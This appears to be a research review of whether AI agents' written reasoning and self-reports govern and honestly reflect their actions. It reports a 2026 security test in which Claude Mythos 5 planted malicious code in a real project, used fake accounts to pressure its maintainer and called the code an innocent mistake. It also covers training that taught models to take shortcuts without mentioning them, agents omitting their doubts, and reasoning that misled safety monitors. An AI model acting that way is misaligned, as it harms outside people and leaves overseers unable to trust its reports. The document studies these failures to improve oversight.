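The evaluation has a related weakness because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the finished planners. Part of the 18-point gain may therefore come from the planner learning Gemini's standards, including its mistakes.

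The row for swapped reasoning illustrates how consistency scores can miss causal influence. That method evaluates reasoning by replacing it with alternatives from a store of earlier runs, so it tests causal influence more directly than Pinocchio does. Yet its consistency score was almost the same as that of training for accurate paths alone. The method may have failed, or it may have given the text more control over the path without making the text read any better. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by overwriting the decision in each trained planner and measuring whether the path changes to match. It would also show whether Pinocchio's planner had become more faithful or only more consistent.

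The critic can still be useful for catching open contradictions. When a cyclist appeared in one altered scene, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but sped up. Pinocchio's planner wrote that it should brake, and braked. The critic is less useful against omissions, since it can compare only the reasons the planner gives. If the car brakes mainly because the vehicle in front is braking, but the text cites a pedestrian on the crossing, all five pairs can still be consistent.

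### Answers written into a map

Designers can also build in the link from words to action instead of relying on training to create it. SAIN, the robot controller with the route bonus that researchers could turn off, does this by converting each answer into a lasting record. Cao and colleagues point out that other navigation systems often treat an answer as temporary text, which may stop having any effect once the robot enters another room. SAIN stores a description of the target as a list of facts, and a yes or no about a particular object as a label on that object. When the answer gives directions, a language model selects the path on the robot's map that fits them best, and the program marks that path.

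The robot then scores each unexplored area and heads for the one with the highest score:

score = visual match × route factor × history factor × room factor

The route factor depends on the distance d between the area and the marked path:

route factor = 1 + 3 · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. An area on the path has a factor of 4, and an area far from it has a factor of 1. If the other factors are equal, the robot will depart from the directions only when somewhere else looks more than four times as promising. Few trained networks allow such an exact statement about how much an answer counts. The history factor is a weaker bonus that continues in the direction of earlier answers and fades gradually. Without it, the success rate fell from 25.4% to 20.8%.

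The robot's reasons for asking are also explicit. It asks for directions at a junction if it hasn't asked about that junction before and hasn't yet confirmed an object as the target. It asks whether an object is the right one only when its estimate of the match falls between two thresholds. A researcher can check these conditions in the robot's records instead of inferring from its behaviour why it asked.

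This design has drawbacks. An answer that doesn't fit one of the record types has no lasting effect, so the robot couldn't use "the kitchen is locked until noon". The program can also record an answer wrongly, and the robot will act on the mistake for a long time. Once the program labels an object as confirmed, the robot stops exploring and drives to it. In 500 episodes without dialogue, the robot stopped 106 times without having come within three metres of the target. With unlimited questions, it did so 191 times, although it also succeeded more often and took less than half as many steps.

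SAIN also asks more questions, averaging 4.58 per episode, while a system trained end to end on the same task averaged 1.76 and succeeded 20.2% of the time. SAIN's fixed route begins only after language models have interpreted the person's answer. A researcher can verify that the robot followed the marked path, but can't tell from the record alone whether that path was what the person meant.

The equivalent for written reasoning would be to give the component that chooses the action only the text, without the images or the prompt. This would guarantee that the text controls the action, but the text might still not mean what it appears to mean, because it could carry a code, as Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted words could.

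### Private codes and language drift

Language drift, in which words lose their ordinary meaning, can happen even while the words control an agent's actions. An agent with this problem would pass any test in which researchers swap its words and look for a change in its actions.

The guessing game of Kottur and colleagues was an early demonstration that rewarding success does not produce a language people can understand, although its two programs invented their code and did not drift away from English. The researchers tried to coax the programs towards a readable code by restricting how they could communicate:

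| Symbols for questions / answers | What the symbols came to mean | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | a pair of answers stood for a whole object | 25.6% |
| 3 / 12 | the meaning of an answer depended on the task and the turn | 38.5% |
| 3 / 4, and the answerer has no memory | each question stood for one property, and each answer for one value of it | 74.4% |

All three versions were perfect on the objects used in training, so the reward did not favor the readable code. The second version is the most surprising because the programs developed a complicated language when they had exactly the symbols needed for a simpler one. The objects had three properties with four values each, and the programs had one question symbol for each property and one answer symbol for each value. They developed the simple language only when the answerer could no longer distinguish the first turn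 from the second.

Those restrictions would be hard to apply to an agent that speaks English and needs its memory, but the results on new objects suggest another way to detect a code. A code that gives each familiar case its own label tends to fail on unfamiliar combinations, while one that names properties separately still works on most of them.

One of the driving results may be a case of drift. When training rewarded reasoning that predicts the path, overall consistency fell from 27.7% to 25.0% in the German scenes and from 31.8% to 24.7% in the American ones. We would expect this drop if the text had begun to carry information about the path in a form that only the planner could use. However, the paths also improved much less than with the other methods, so the training may have worked badly.

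Drift also exposes an unstated assumption in the proof by Foutter and colleagues, which holds only if the words mean the same thing to the planner as they do to the judge. A planner that writes "turn left" whenever it is going to turn right can satisfy their definition of a faithful planner, because its text fully controls its path and overwriting the text changes the path every time. But any judge would find the words and the path inconsistent.

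This favours consistency critics, because a critic that reads words in their ordinary sense will penalise "turn left" before a right turn, while a test based only on intervention will not. Researchers therefore need interventions to test whether the text affects the action, and a critic or a human reader to check whether the text's ordinary meaning matches the action.

Another common safeguard, which CIGAsk uses, is to penalise a model during training for word choices that are improbable under a frozen earlier version of itself. This discourages strange wording but is less effective when an ordinary sentence takes on an extra meaning, as "Mike has a hat" apparently did for the two programs that described pictures to each other.

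### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Training can also loosen the tie between reasoning and action. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how this happened by accident at Google. A penalty meant to stop shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was also acting on the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

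Someone who judged the training by reading the reasoning would have overestimated its success. If the two figures cover the same cases, total shortcuts fell by about 46%, but unmentioned ones rose by about 77%.

Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and mentioning it loses 2. The model scores −1 for taking the shortcut openly, 0 for avoiding it and 1 for taking it silently. Training will therefore favour taking the shortcut silently whenever the model can. If Bürger and colleagues are right that a factor becomes visible when it needs many written steps of its own, a shortcut that took long planning would be harder to hide.

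Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But not penalising the reasoning may not be enough to protect it. A research note called *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how a penalty on the final output can also affect the reasoning. A model's reasoning influences the output that follows, so harmless-looking reasoning makes harmless-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. To study this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve text puzzles and deducted reward whenever a particular word appeared in its output.

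CIGAsk could have a similar side effect. It spreads the reward for the final result over every token the model wrote, including its thinking, and that reward includes a 0.3-point penalty for asking about a clear query. Training may therefore discourage both the question and the thoughts that led to it. If those thoughts expressed real doubt, the model could learn to stop writing about its doubts while still having them. Researchers could check for this by comparing how often the model mentions uncertainty before and after training, on queries where its answers vary between attempts.

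Pinocchio deliberately puts training pressure on the reasoning. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, it compares the text with the images and the path, so a planner can't satisfy it just by leaving out what the car is about to do, though the planner can still leave out the reason. Developers who train with such a critic should therefore test the planner in ways the training did not reward, for example by overwriting its decision or removing from the images an object its text never mentions.

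## What advanced agents told people about their own actions

People who rely on an agent at work usually can't overwrite its reasoning or look inside its network. They have what it tells them and any log that was kept of its commands and their results. The agent's account can fail to match the log in three ways that are easy to confuse. The agent may call an act harmful and then do it, so that its statement did not govern its action. It may omit something it did or something that influenced it. It may also report something false, such as claiming that a deliberate act was an accident.

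### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

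In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. During the run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

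The log recorded what the model did and wrote, but not whether it believed what it wrote. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

In July, Anthropic disclosed other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises. It said the models had mistakenly believed the targets were simulated, based on how often they called them simulated in their reasoning. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

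### Replaying the incident

Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a written summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. To replay the AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the model had found the project only through a keyword search, and that the attack would affect real people.

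The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, the model resumed its task while a program without internet access simulated the results of its commands. In others, the researchers asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

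The clarifications changed the answers but not the actions. With about four of them, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 it continued the attack in every run, as it had with none. (Runs in which it only prepared a further attack also counted as continuing.)

The model did take the summary into account. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so an order had far more effect than facts about who would get hurt. One reason may be that the summary with those facts still listed the attack among the next steps, which gave the model a plan to follow as well as reasons against it.

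Five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also often attacked in conditions where they answered that an attack would harm real people. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and at most slight in the others.

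### Answers as forecasts of action

Suppose a company interviews an agent before deployment and approves it if it can tell which actions would hurt people. Given enough facts, Mythos 5 would usually have passed this interview, and it would then have attacked.

The interview fails partly because the agent has to judge whether an act is harmful rather than predict whether it would do it. An agent can judge an act harmful and do it anyway, so Mythos 5's answers may have been sincere. If so, the company's mistake would be assuming that an agent's judgement determines its choice.

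Asking an agent about its actions can also lead it to make a judgement it would not otherwise have made. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the agent may never have considered such harm. Similarly, the models in Su and Cardie's study recognised ambiguous questions when asked to look for ambiguity, but otherwise answered them without mentioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to test this.

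Mythos 5's answer also depended on when it was asked. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned it after every turn, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. It doesn't seem to have learned anything that would justify the change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the results of the commands and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

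In its study of the other incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

A more direct way to forecast an agent's actions is to put it in many similar situations and record what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 0% to 8% of runs.

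The written reasoning still provided information that these rates did not. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping. Opus 5, which tried in 1% of runs, mainly cited harm or the limits of the exercise. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 would be more dangerous in a setting with fewer obstacles, but Opus 5 would not. A researcher could test this by removing the obstacles.

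### Statements that did not govern the action

In the replays, evidence that the maintainer was real did not make attacks less common, as it should have if Mythos 5 attacked because it had concluded that the maintainer was simulated. That conclusion was therefore not necessary for the attack, although it may have contributed in some runs.

Anthropic found a similar result when it studied an incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When the researchers reran the model with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times in the original log, Mythos 5 responded to a sign that the environment was real by remarking that its next action would succeed either way. That remark may be the most informative one in the log, because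 it shows that the model's plan did not depend on whether the environment was real.

Mythos 5's arguments also suggest that it concluded the maintainer wasn't real because of what it was doing. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also have. In 17%, Mythos 5 assumed that the attack was authorised and argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise, because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider.

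Järviniemi and colleagues found that every invalid argument supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which a model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the maintainer was real and anyone arguing for a simulation was therefore more likely to need a bad argument. Two other findings are harder to explain without motivated reasoning. Invalid arguments increased as the attack continued, and Anthropic found that fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the software-library incident without the history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

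A single log could not have established any of this, because it shows only the order of statements and actions. In one of Anthropic's other incidents, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped immediately. The stop may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. The log alone would suggest that the realisation caused the stop.

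Unfounded reasoning of this kind can also mislead the people or programs that read it. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, and found that they would have missed the software-library incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### Completed actions that agents did not disclose

Omissions are simpler to study when an agent should have told its user about a particular fact. Zhao and colleagues' reservation tasks provide such a fact because the agent has to cancel a booking that may not be the right one. Under their standard, an agent may act on an unsettled assumption if it tells the user about the assumption while the action can still be undone. For example, it could cancel one of two matching reservations and then mention the other.

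To test this, they told 13 older agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool for restoring the record. The search displayed one match but reported two. Agents that had held back when the action was permanent now acted more often, and 12 of the 13 acted in at least some runs. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so users often didn't know that the record might need restoring.

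Here a log is enough to establish the omission, because it contains the report of two matches, the cancellation and everything the agent told the user. It doesn't show why the agent left out the second match. Most of the older agents could report a second match when asked separately, so they are unlikely to have omitted it out of ignorance, but their instructions described only their role and did not ask them to report doubts. The result also doesn't apply directly to the newest models, which were not in this test and never acted in the permanent version.

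### Influences that agents did not mention

An agent can describe everything it did and still leave out what influenced it. A log won't reveal this kind of omission, because detecting an influence requires someone to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with added hints, like those of Zaman and Srivastava. They looked at the cases where a model switched its answer to the one the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, models trained in six settings with faulty scoring learned to exploit the faults on nearly every problem. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

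Both models are now old, but newer ones also leave things out. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed that training can make this worse. For Mythos 5, the closest comparable evidence is about its suspicion that it is being tested. In the system card, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes significant rates of this awareness, which is "not always verbalized".

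Järviniemi and colleagues tested Mythos 5 in 100 scenarios. In 2% of runs, the model raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named such a test as at least part of the purpose in 45% of its answers. This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment, because the question may have prompted the idea and nobody showed that an unspoken suspicion had changed what the model did.

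### False reports

During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 also told people things that its own log contradicts. The news site Semafor reported that Mythos 5 presented its malicious code as an innocent mistake. It also used fake accounts, each posing as a separate person. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

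The model's remarks about simulated personas may have had no effect on anything, but its messages to the maintainer were part of the attack and were meant to change what someone else did. That makes them poor evidence about the model's reasons, and the log of its commands clearly shows that they were untrue.

A false statement can also be an honest mistake, but a log can help show this only if it includes what the agent had seen. In the simulated shop of Zhao and colleagues, an agent told a customer "I found your account, Yara" and then cancelled an order in the account of another customer with the same name. The search tool had returned only the wrong account, with no sign that a second one existed. Agents using this tool changed the wrong account in 11.6% of conversations, and in 9.3% of conversations they did so without questioning whose account it was. When the tool returned both accounts,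 those figures fell to 5.1% and 0.9%, so most of the unquestioned errors came from missing information rather than an unwillingness to mention doubts.

Even a complete log shows only that the information was available. Some of the file-handling agents described earlier moved files that their instructions listed as locked, apparently without intending to deceive anyone. The case for deception is stronger with Mythos 5, because in a replay its reasoning included how to disguise the malicious code.

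### When a model suspects a test

Researchers need replays to find out whether a statement governed an action, but an agent may behave differently in a replay if it suspects a test. It may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects no harm, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave well because it thinks somebody is examining its conduct, and so look safer than it is.

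GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that the results of its commands were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays. This suspicion is unlikely to explain Mythos 5's behaviour, since Mythos 5 considered the possibility in its reasoning in only 9% of its replays of the incident. Later Anthropic models attacked less, but they also suspected an alignment evaluation much more often, so the improvement could reflect better training or better detection of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

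A direct question about harm to a real person looks more like a test of conduct than the middle of a long hacking task does, so models may also suspect a test more when answering than when acting. Some of the gap between their answers and actions could come from giving the answer they think an examiner wants. Anthropic's observer experiment is some evidence against this, since Mythos 5 admitted more when it thought outsiders would not see its answers, but that experiment concerned a different incident.

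Simulation also changes which statements are true. Mythos 5 was wrong when it said in July that the maintainer was simulated, but the same statement was correct in the replays, because a program played the maintainer. To detect biased reasoning in a replay, a researcher therefore has to judge whether the evidence given to the model supported its conclusion, rather than whether the conclusion was true.

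An agent's claim to be in a simulation is not a reliable sign that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that such claims appeared in 0.76% of its internal use of a model for real work. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.
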